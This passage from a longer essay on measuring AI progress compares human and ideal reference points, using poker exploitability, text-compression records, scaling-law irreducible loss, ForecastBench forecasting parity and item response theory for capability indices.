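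It is unclear whether anyone has since drawn a fuller graph or run a version of the test on the language models of 2025 or 2026. The full test would be expensive because an agent has to choose a billion actions, over 100,000 cycles in each of 10,000 environments. A language model that took one second per action would need about 32 years, or 12 days with 1,000 copies at once. A person working at the same speed would need 28 hours for a single environment. Shorter trials would cost less but could penalize slow learners, as they did with MC-AIXI.

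## Measuring machines against the best possible result in one domain

Universal intelligence is meant to cover every domain at once, and nobody can calculate its ideal. An ideal reference is much easier to use in a single domain where someone knows the best possible result, or can at least prove a limit on it. The distance between a system's result and the best possible one is its optimality gap, which shrinks towards zero as machines improve.

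To put different domains on one graph, the plotter can divide the gap by the distance between perfect and random performance:

gap = (best − score)/(best − random)

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. Random answers score 25 on average, so a system that scores 85 has a gap of 15/75, or 20 percent. The gap is one minus the result of the Atari formula, with the best possible score in place of the human's.

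Sometimes only a limit on the best possible result is known. If a program finds a delivery route of 1,000 kilometres and a mathematician proves that no route can be shorter than 960, the program's route is at most 40 kilometres too long and may be the shortest possible. The graph should then show a range instead of a point.

### Solved games

Beating the best human players does not show that a program plays perfectly. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) call a game weakly solved when someone has found a strategy that secures at least the game's theoretical value from the opening position, for either player, with reasonable computing resources. Chinook, a checkers program by Jonathan Schaeffer's team, won a world championship against people in the 1990s, but the team did not solve checkers until 2007, when it found that the game's value is a draw.

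Checkers gives the graph an end point, but wins, draws and losses are a coarse measure of earlier programs. Poker allows a finer measure because players win and lose different amounts. Researchers have solved one version, heads-up limit Texas hold'em, which has two players, hidden cards and fixed bet sizes. It has 3.19 × 10^14 situations in which a player must make a decision.

Optimal play in this game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone. If the players take turns as dealer, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, measured how far programs were from this by their exploitability, the average amount per hand that a program loses to the opponent who does best against it.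 If that opponent wins w₁ per hand from one seat and w₂ from the other, relative to the cards and positions evening out, the exploitability is

ε = (w₁ + w₂)/2

This opponent knows how often the program bluffs in every situation, but not which cards it holds. Exploitability is usually measured in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and the small blind is half as much. A player who always folds loses the big blind in half the hands and the small blind in the other half, so its exploitability is 750 mbb per hand.

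Finding the best counter-strategy used to require visiting each of the game's 9.17 × 10^17 states, which would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson and colleagues grouped the states that look the same to a spectator who can't see the private cards. A player may hold any of up to 1,326 hands in such a group, and the computer can calculate the probabilities for all these hands once and reuse the results. With some further optimizations, the calculation took 76 processor-days, or about a day on 72 processors.

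The table lists the exploitability figures from Bowling and colleagues alongside a normalised gap. The random player in the formula is a program that calls half the time and raises half the time, and its exploitability is 2,406.55 mbb.

| Year | Program | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Normalised gap | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Polaris | 275.9 | 11.5% | 26.2 |
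| 2008 | Polaris | 235.3 | 9.8% | 22.2 |
| 2009 | Hyperborean | 440.8 | 18.3% | 18.9 |
| 2010 | Hyperborean | 135.4 | 5.6% | 10.8 |
| 2011 | Hyperborean | 106.0 | 4.4% | 8.0 |
| 2012 | CFR-BR | 37.1 | 1.5% | 9.2 |
| 2014 | Cepheus | 0.986 | 0.04% | 0 |

Replacing the random player with one who always folds makes every gap 3.2 times as large and raises Polaris's 2008 gap to 31 percent. The proportional fall from year to year stays the same.

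Polaris narrowly lost to professional players in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. The best counter-strategy would still have won 235 mbb a hand from Polaris, nearly five times the 50 mbb that professionals aim to win from weaker players. The professionals had no realistic way to win that much, since they would have needed to know Polaris's complete strategy. A graph with a human reference would therefore show little of interest after 2008, but exploitability, the amount the best counter-strategy would win, fell by a factor of about 240 over the next six years.

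People are hard to plot on the same axis because the calculation needs a probability for every action in every situation, which no person can supply. But they can play against Cepheus, the program that solved the game. Bowling and colleagues put it online and ranked the visitors who had played at least 500 hands by their results. Even the top fifth lost 87 mbb a hand, more than the 75 lost by a program from 2003. These visitors were not necessarily professionals.

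The last column of the table also shows that the two measures can rank programs differently. Hyperborean became much more exploitable in 2009, yet it lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 programs had. In the 2010 computer poker competition, the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300 mbb and Hyperborean had 135, but Johanson and colleagues report that Rockhopper beat Hyperborean by 3 mbb a hand, give or take 2. The rankings can differ because exploitability measures the worst case, and a program's usual opponents may never find its weaknesses.

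Programmers had been training poker programs on simplified versions of the game, assuming that lower exploitability there meant lower exploitability in real poker. At first it did, but with more training, exploitability slowly rose in the real game while it kept falling in the simplified one, so the simplified measure was an unreliable proxy for the real one.

Bowling and colleagues had to decide how small a gap from perfect play would count as solving the poker game. They imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, which comes to about 61 million hands. Luck gives the result of a single hand a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over this lifetime has a standard error of 0.64 thousandths of a big blind (mbb). Multiplying by 1.64, for 95 percent confidence, gives a threshold of about 1 mbb. Their program, Cepheus, reached a gap just under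 this threshold after 68.5 days of calculation on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores, and the team announced the result in January 2015.

The method fails in no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, because the game is far too large for an exact calculation. Lisý (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a simple counter-strategy whose winnings set a minimum for the gap. By this test, existing programs were "remarkably poor" approximations of optimal play. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that competition programs lost four times as much to the same counter-strategy as they would have lost by folding every hand. Against DeepStack itself, the counter-strategy lost more than 350 mbb a hand. That is a good sign, but a better opponent might beat DeepStack, so its gap is unknown. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training a program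 to find such opponents, which gives a tighter minimum but no maximum.

### Compression as a test of prediction

Text prediction has a much longer record than poker and covers far more of what people know. Researchers measure it in bits per character. If a program gives probability p to the character that comes next, it can store that character in −log₂ p bits. A character with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes 4. The decompressor runs the same predictor, so it can recover each character from the stored bits and use it to predict the next. Better predictions therefore produce a smaller file. Without prediction, each character takes one byte, or 8 bits.

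Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, proposed text compression as a test of AI. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), he argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. A good compressor has to assign a higher probability to "recognize speech" than to "reckon eyes peach", for example, although the two phrases sound alike.

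Marcus Hutter pays a prize for compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia. The size of the decompressor counts as well, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program. The records, including the starting record for each file, come from the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*.

| Date | Original file | Record size in bytes | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
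| March 2006 | 100 MB | 18,324,887 | 1.47 |
| September 2006 | 100 MB | 17,073,018 | 1.37 |
| May 2007 | 100 MB | 16,481,655 | 1.32 |
| May 2009 | 100 MB | 15,949,688 | 1.28 |
| November 2017 | 100 MB | 15,284,944 | 1.22 |
| July 2019 | 1 GB | 116,673,681 | 0.93 |
| May 2021 | 1 GB | 115,352,938 | 0.92 |
| July 2023 | 1 GB | 114,156,155 | 0.91 |
| February 2024 | 1 GB | 112,578,322 | 0.90 |
| September 2024 | 1 GB | 110,793,128 | 0.89 |

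The September 2024 record still stood on the prize's list in April 2026, although programmers have prepared newer entries such as *cmix-obias*.

The apparent leap between 2017 and 2019 comes from switching to a longer file. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists results for both files, and the program phda9 1.8 compresses the shorter one to 1.20 bits per character and the longer one to 0.93. Such programs learn from the text as they compress it, so a longer file gives them more to learn from. A graph should show the two files as separate lines.

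Mahoney's own ranking uses the longer file and doesn't apply the prize's limits on memory and time. In March 2026 the leader was nncp, a neural-network program, at 107,261,318 bytes, or 0.86 bits per character. The common compression program gzip scores 2.58 bits per character.

Neither series follows the best language models. A model that takes up more than 0.111 gigabytes would miss the prize record even if it predicted every character perfectly, because its size counts toward the total. Leaving out the model's size would create a different problem, since most language models were probably trained on this old Wikipedia text. The prize's entrants may also have tuned their programs to the one test file. In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries were tuned this way and asks whether a program that compresses the file better is more intelligent.

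### The unknown limit of English

Turning bits per character into an optimality gap requires the lowest figure any predictor could reach, which is the entropy of the text. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a guessing game to estimate the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character. A person read a passage and guessed the next character until they got it right, and the number of guesses showed how predictable the text was.

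Shannon's game gives a range because it does not show how confident people are. Someone who guesses "e" correctly may have been 51 or 99 percent sure. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next character, which reveals their confidence. In a forum thread titled *I wrote a program to filter out the junk and generate readable English*, Mahoney objects that betting is so tedious that Cover and King could measure only one sentence. His own simulations of Shannon's game suggest 0.9 to 1.1 bits, which he calls speculative. Later researchers have recruited far more people. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites a large 2019 experiment with workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

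All these experiments measure how well people predict, so a better predictor could achieve a lower figure. The Wikipedia records are already below 1 bit, partly because the file contains formatting code that is more regular than prose. Shannon's figure can't serve as the limit for that file.

Uncertainty about the limit affects how fast progress seems. Between 2006 and 2017 the record for the shorter file fell from 1.47 to 1.22 bits. The gap between the record and the limit shrank by more than half (from 0.47 to 0.22) if the limit is 1.0, but by less than a third (from 0.87 to 0.62) if it is 0.6.

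Language models have made the limit look less certain. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played a version of Shannon's game with four models and gave them up to about 10,000 characters of context. Shannon had thought that predictions would stop improving after about 100 characters. On ordinary web text, the models' predictions were still slowly improving at 10,000, with no sign of levelling off. Predictions for poems did seem to level off, but at a higher number of bits. The results are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character of a long enough text approaches zero, but do not establish it.

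### People against language models

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people go through random web pages and guess the next token, one token at a time. After each guess, they saw the right answer. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every participant.

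Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent. The way models divide words into tokens may have confused the players. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

A single guess also doesn't show how confident a person is, so in a second experiment 54 people judged how likely one token was compared with another. Their answers gave an estimate of how many bits per token people would need. People again did worse than small models such as GPT-2-large. The estimate used only 120 passages. The method also tends to make any predictor look better than it is, but this error favours the people, so it doesn't explain why they did worse.

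Shlegeris and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which a group of 50 people correctly predicted 28 percent of the words in a podcast transcript and GPT-2, a model from 2019, predicted 36 percent. Machines had passed people on this measure by 2019, years before they could do most office work. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may predict better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and could still be poor at planning.

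Shlegeris and colleagues reject an often-repeated claim that people were far better than GPT-3 at predicting text. The researchers behind the claim had asked people to rate how human some sentences sounded, not to predict text. They then fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak models and extended it far beyond those models to get a figure for humans.

### The loss that no model can remove

Companies that train language models also need to know how much improvement is left. They measure a model's loss, the average of −log p over the tokens it has to predict, usually with natural logarithms. The unit is then the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. A common formula for the loss, known as a scaling law, is

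L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is that due to its limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. If the formula is right, L − E is therefore an optimality gap.

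Nobody can observe E, because that would take an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Researchers instead estimate it by training models of various sizes and choosing the values of E, A, B, α and β that best fit the results. Suppose three models have 10^8, 10^9 and 10^10 parameters and so much data that the third term is negligible. If their losses are 2.50, 2.10 and 1.90, the formula fits exactly when E is 1.70, because the losses then exceed E by 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, halving at each step. If the largest model's loss were 1.92 instead, the estimate of E would be 1.77, and if it were 1.88, the estimate would be 1.61.

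| Loss of the largest model | Fitted E | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.88 | 1.61 | 0.27 |
| 1.90 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| 1.92 | 1.77 | 0.15 |

A change of about 1 percent in one measurement moves the gap, L − E, by a quarter or more. The model with the worst loss also seems to be the closest to perfect. A plot of L − E by year should therefore use a single fitted value of E for every model and show how far that value could be wrong.

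Measured losses give only an upper bound on E. If a model reaches a loss of 1.9 on some text, the text's entropy is at most 1.9, but no experiment rules out a better predictor. E also depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the model is given. The formula has no term for context length, and Scheibner and colleagues found that longer contexts keep lowering the loss on web text.

Even comparing E with Shannon's figure requires care, because the result depends on the number of characters per token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a measured loss of 2.56 nats per token and describes it as consistent with 1 bit per character. That loss equals 3.69 bits per token, or between 0.92 and 1.23 bits per character at the three to four characters per token that the paper assumes. One of the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested averages 4.79 characters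 per token on web text. At that average, the same loss would be 0.77 bits per character.

### Where the optimality gap misleads

Most valuable work has no known optimum. Nobody can calculate the best possible legal brief or cancer drug, and in forecasting, nobody knows how much of the future is predictable. A perfect benchmark score is not always a substitute for the optimum. If the answer key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95 and appears to have room to improve, while one that has memorized the key scores 100.

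A tiny gap in one domain also isn't evidence of breadth. Cepheus plays poker almost perfectly, but only with two players and fixed bets. It can't play no-limit poker or checkers. Averaging the gaps from many domains would reward broader systems, but would bring back the problem of how to weight the domains.

Similar reductions in the gap can also differ greatly in importance. Between 2007 and 2008, Polaris's exploitability fell by 41 mbb, and the program went from narrowly losing to professionals to narrowly beating them. Between 2012 and 2014, the lowest exploitability achieved fell by 36 mbb, which took the game from unsolved to essentially solved.

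In text, average loss can give little weight to the predictions that matter most. For example, a document of 10,000 tokens might include 10 that are the results of difficult calculations. A model that learns to do the calculations might save 8 bits on each, or 80 bits in total. Another model might learn to place commas slightly better and save 0.1 bits on each of 2,000 tokens, or 200 bits. The second model's loss falls by two and a half times as much, although most people would rather have the first.

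## Choosing between a human and an ideal reference

For most work, nobody knows the best possible result, which is a practical reason to use a human reference instead of an ideal one. Supporters of the two references also disagree in principle about whether anyone can measure intelligence without using people as the standard.

### Chollet's case for a human frame

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) starts from the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, all algorithms that search for solutions do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. An algorithm can therefore beat chance only over a limited range of problems, which Chollet calls its scope. The problems in our universe are not all equally likely, so the theorem does not rule out an intelligence that suits all of them, but Chollet argues that human intelligence does not.

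He compares it with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so sports tests would show a general fitness factor, much as IQ tests show a general factor of intelligence. But no amount of fitness prepares a person for the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People can quickly find a close-to-shortest route through a few points on a map. When they look for the longest route, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest rules, which is to go to the farthest remaining point each time. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and almost helpless in four.

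Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a stated scope, and that researchers can currently make meaningful assessments only within the scope of tasks relevant to people. He therefore calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

Legg and Veness had already tested agents on randomly generated programs in 2011, so the claim about what researchers can assess needs some defence. But running a test is easier than showing that it measures intelligence. Psychologists validate IQ tests by checking that the scores predict things people value, such as success at school, and it is hard to say what a score on random programs should predict. Legg and Hutter noticed the same difficulty with animals, and remarked that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the check were the number of offspring.

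### The case for an absolute scale

Legg and Hutter nevertheless thought a human standard "far too limited and anthropocentric" for many machines. They wanted to compare people, dogs, flies, robots and prediction algorithms. Psychologists write separate tests for children and adults, but separate tests would not allow comparisons between systems with very different speeds, senses and surroundings. Tests designed by people may also favour human senses. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell. A ranking among people also cannot distinguish between machines that all outperform the best person.

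José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the anytime test with David Dowe, calls the wider project universal psychometrics and sets it out in his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. Chollet describes the project as an attempt to measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale, with no special place for humans. Wang's *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) groups the book with Legg and Hutter's measure, as approaches that consider every problem a system can solve. A measure based on a single species could not cover all of those problems.

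An absolute scale still needs a scope. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't depend on what people can do, and it escapes the No Free Lunch theorem by giving simple environments more weight. But someone has to choose the reference machine, and that choice affects which environments count as simple.

### Tasks and references are separate choices

Chollet's argument is mainly about which tasks to set, while Legg and Hutter's objection applies most strongly to using human results as the measure of success. Someone drawing a graph can make these two choices separately, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

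| Tasks | Compared with people | Compared with an ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen because they matter to people | Atari scores against world records | Poker programs against perfect play |
| Artificial or randomly generated | Insa-Cabrera's 2011 test of people and Q-learning | Universal intelligence |

Choosing human tasks does not require choosing a human reference. Poker is a human game, for example, but a program's exploitability does not depend on how people play it.

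Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account how hard it is to generalise. The definition doesn't include a human score, but humans are still the reference for the scope of tasks and the prior knowledge. His ARC puzzles, for instance, are meant to require only knowledge that people are probably born with, such as the idea that objects don't suddenly vanish.

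Chollet restricts knowledge in this way because developers can otherwise raise a program's skill by giving it more training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. This is a good reason to control what a machine knows before comparing it with people, but not to end the scale at human level. Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper bound.

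Legg and Hutter's objection also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. If two systems both forecast elections better than any person, we can still tell which is better by comparing their errors, even though the task is a human one. The objection still holds for systems that can't attempt the task, such as a fly or the checkers programs of the 1960s. A graph that goes back to the 1960s has to leave those programs out, score them as if they were guessing, or use more abstract tasks.

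### Forecasts plotted both ways

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, lets us plot the same results against both references. It asks language models for the probability of future events, so the answers can't be in their training data. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a new round of 500 questions starts every two weeks. Half the questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A program uses data series to generate the other half, such as whether a certain measure of expected inflation will have risen in a year.

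The human reference comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The score is the Brier score, the mean of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o, the outcome, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Because forecasters answer different sets of questions, ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty.

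The table gives results published in October 2025. The gap is the optimality gap, calculated using the score of someone who always answers 50 percent instead of a random player's score. The last column assumes the best possible forecaster would score 0.06, which is a made-up figure.

| Forecaster | Released or surveyed | Brier score | Gap if 0 is possible | Gap if 0.06 is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
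| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.131 | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.101 | 40% | 22% |
| Superforecasters | July 2024 | 0.081 | 32% | 11% |

With superforecasters as the reference, the graph gives a date when models would match them. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year. GPT-4.5 was 0.020 behind the superforecasters, which at that rate suggests that models would match them 15 months after its release, in May 2026. The line Bastani and colleagues fitted to the best models reached the superforecasters' score later, in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The fitted line gives a later date because GPT-4.5 scored better than the line's value for February 2025, when it was released, which was about 0.109.

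Using perfect foresight as the reference gives no comparable date. If extended, the fitted line reaches 0 in late 2031 and then turns negative, which no Brier score can do. The trend must flatten before it reaches 0, because some events are uncertain even to the best forecaster, and no improvement in AI can remove that part of the gap. If an event has a true chance q of happening, the best forecast is q, and its expected score is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for a 90 percent chance and 0.25 for a coin toss.

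Nobody knows how large that part is for ForecastBench. For a weather office that forecasts rain every day, analysts can split the Brier score into components such as calibration (whether events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time). Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the standard methods are hard to apply to questions on mixed topics and time spans. Even a successful split would not give the limit, because a better-informed forecaster might distinguish between days that the office treats alike.

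The choice of scale also affects the two references differently. In March 2026 the institute replaced the Brier score on its leaderboard with the Brier Index, which for a Brier score b is

(1 − √b) × 100

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 at that time, or 70.6 on the index. Always answering 50 percent scores 50 on the index, and perfect foresight scores 100. As a share of the distance between those two reference points, the superforecasters' remaining gap to perfect foresight is 34 percent on the Brier score and 59 percent on the index, for the same forecasts.

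Changing the scale doesn't affect the date of a crossing that has already happened, because both scales rank forecasters in the same order, but it does shift a predicted crossing, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Here the change moved the expected date of parity from March to May 2027. This shift is small compared with the uncertainty in the fit. On the new scale, the interval ran from April 2026 to May 2028.

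### Whether machines have reached the human line

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41 percent of the time. Chance could also explain the differences between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

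Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The institute said its results fitted parity better than they fitted an AI lead. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, published by Lightning Rod, whose own models take part, noted that the superforecasters still ranked first overall. But if July is the right date, the forecast made nine months earlier was off by only four months.

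The larger difficulty is that the human line is old. The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024. GPT-4.5 was given none of the same questions, so the two can be compared only through models that shared questions with each. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cites trials in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

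A commenter on the forum version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the comparison puts the machines at a disadvantage. The human line is the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member, while the machine was a single model. Cassi's system partly addresses this objection because it combines several models.

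The superforecasters' line moves on the published graph even though their forecasts are frozen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, found that their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026. The index depends partly on the average difficulty of all the market questions, and the newer questions were harder. Cassi's system stood at 76.6 in August, above the human score for August but below the one for April. A plot of when a system passes the human score therefore has to use scores from the same day's leaderboard.

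Metaculus, a forecasting platform, updates its human reference each season by having professionals compete with AI systems. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its general community in April 2026 and its professionals in mid-2027. Wilson (2026) gives the average score per question for a team of the best bots relative to a team of professionals, where 0 is a tie, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

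| Season | Bots relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant, but in the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. In September, an AI won a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

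The two benchmarks have different weaknesses, but both suggest that by mid-2026 machines roughly matched very good human forecasters on ordinary questions. They do not establish that machines were ahead, and the result does not extend to every kind of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that researchers in the field still expected top superforecasters to do better on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

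July 2026 does not stand out on a graph with an ideal reference. The superforecasters' overall index that month was 69.3, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.094. A system that had just matched them would still have had 38 percent of the distance to perfect foresight left, including the part that nobody can cover.

### Which reference suits which question

Wang sorts AI research by what it tries to reproduce, such as the brain's structure, human behaviour or the ability to solve hard problems, and argues that each aim needs its own standard. Each question that people use a graph to answer also needs its own standard.

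A test of whether machines can replace certain workers should use those workers as the reference, doing their usual tasks with their usual tools. An employer choosing between a machine and a team of forecasters doesn't care how far both are from perfect foresight. Astral Codex Ten puts the price of hiring superforecasters for a problem at thousands of dollars and several weeks, so a slightly less accurate machine could replace them for many purposes. But if the employer mostly needs answers to conditional questions, the relevant crossing is the point where machines match the forecasters on those questions, not on ordinary ones.

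Studying abilities beyond any human requires both references. The best human result shows where such abilities begin, and the distance to an ideal shows how much further a machine could go. Whoever makes the plot also has to say whether "any human" includes groups. Chollet notes that people working together, or with outside aids, can solve problems that one person can't. A machine that beats every individual forecaster may still lose to a good team.

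A brain emulation has to be compared with the particular brain it copies, as Legg's exception for mind uploading implied. Suppose a person gives an event a 60 percent chance, one emulation of that person gives it 62 percent, and another gives it 95 percent. If the event happens, the second emulation has a much better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.144, but it is the worse copy because its forecast differs from the person's by 35 percentage points instead of 2. The comparison is harder if inner workings count too. Wang observes that existing brain models each resemble the brain in different respects, and that researchers disagree about which are necessary.

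A human reference is usually irrelevant to measuring the progress of a research method. Researchers want to know whether this year's method leaves less error than last year's, and comparing both with an ideal or a fixed earlier system will show that. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI recently proposed such a measure and released figures for the perplexity over time of its base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Perplexity is e raised to the model's loss in nats, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next token. If the loss falls from 1.90 to 1.80, perplexity falls from 6.7 to 6.0. Models passed people at predicting text years ago, so a human reference would not show this progress.

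A comparison of methods also has to give each method the same information. ForecastBench runs some of its own models twice on the same market questions, once with the current market price in the instructions and once without. Dominus found that their median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50 percent, and 68.1 with it. Plotting the first result in one year and the second in the next would show a large improvement in forecasting, even though the models were the same.

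### An absolute scale with people marked on it

One graph can show both references. Its vertical axis runs between two points that do not depend on people, such as a constant guess of 50 percent and perfect foresight, and human results appear as marks along it. A new human result adds a mark without moving the machines' scores, whereas on the Atari scale a new human record changes every program's score.

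For ForecastBench's market questions in August 2026, Dominus's figures give these marks.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 percent | 50 |
| Copies the market price shown with the question | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, surveyed in July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's leading system | 76.6 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

The market price is a useful extra mark because forecasters received it with the questions, so they could score 70.9 just by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts matched the prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price convincingly when he tested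 each alone.

Chollet could accept much of this design, and so could Legg and Hutter. It uses tasks that matter to people, and it can still rank machines after they pass every human mark. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, can include human marks in a similar way.

The plotter still has to choose the tasks and their weights. ForecastBench gives market and data questions equal weight, although the superforecasters' score is based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 data questions. Suppose a machine is 4 index points ahead on data questions and 2 behind on market questions. It leads by 1 point with equal weights, but trails by half a point if market questions get three-quarters of the weight. People who hire forecasters for unusual political questions might reasonably prefer the second weighting.

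Choosing the human marks also requires judgement. Marks for the general public, for superforecasters working alone and for a team that discusses its forecasts would all be legitimate. The top of the scale does not show how much of the remaining distance matters. Raising the index from 76 to 80 might be worth a lot of money to an investor but make no difference to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

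## Choosing the unit on the vertical axis

After choosing the tasks and a reference, the plotter must decide what one step up the axis stands for. This choice can change the shape of the curve, as shown by two well-known graphs that share many of the same recent AI models. One uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. The best models' scores rise in a fairly straight line. The other graph, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Its line curves steeply upwards.

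### Unequal steps in raw scores

A raw benchmark score is the simplest unit, but how much it rises with each advance depends on which tasks the designers included. If 60 of a test's 100 problems can be solved with the same trick, a system that learns the trick gains 60 points. If it then masters ten harder techniques, each of which solves one more problem, it gains only 10.

A benchmark also stops showing progress when scores are near either end of its range. According to the data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, the first version of GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. On the competition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 7 percent in June 2024 and GPT-5 reached 87 percent in August 2025. Mathematical progress in early 2023 would therefore look nearly finished or hardly begun, depending on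 which of the two benchmarks was plotted.

### Item response theory

Examiners have a similar problem when they compare students who sat papers of different difficulty. Their usual solution is item response theory, which places test-takers and questions on one scale. It assumes a curve, the link function, that turns the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty into a chance of success. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the idea to whole benchmarks:

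score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The link function σ is the logistic curve,

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

which climbs in an S shape from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 percent.

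If α is 1, a model that scores 88 percent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is 0.88, and a model that scores 27 percent is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart on the capability scale and 61 percentage points apart on the benchmark. Another 3 units would raise the better model's score by only 11 points, from 88 to 99.3 percent.

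A steep benchmark separates similar models well but covers a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, which uses coloured grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, and about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. A rise from 50 to 60 percent therefore corresponds to about 5 points of capability on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI.

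### How overlapping benchmarks make one index

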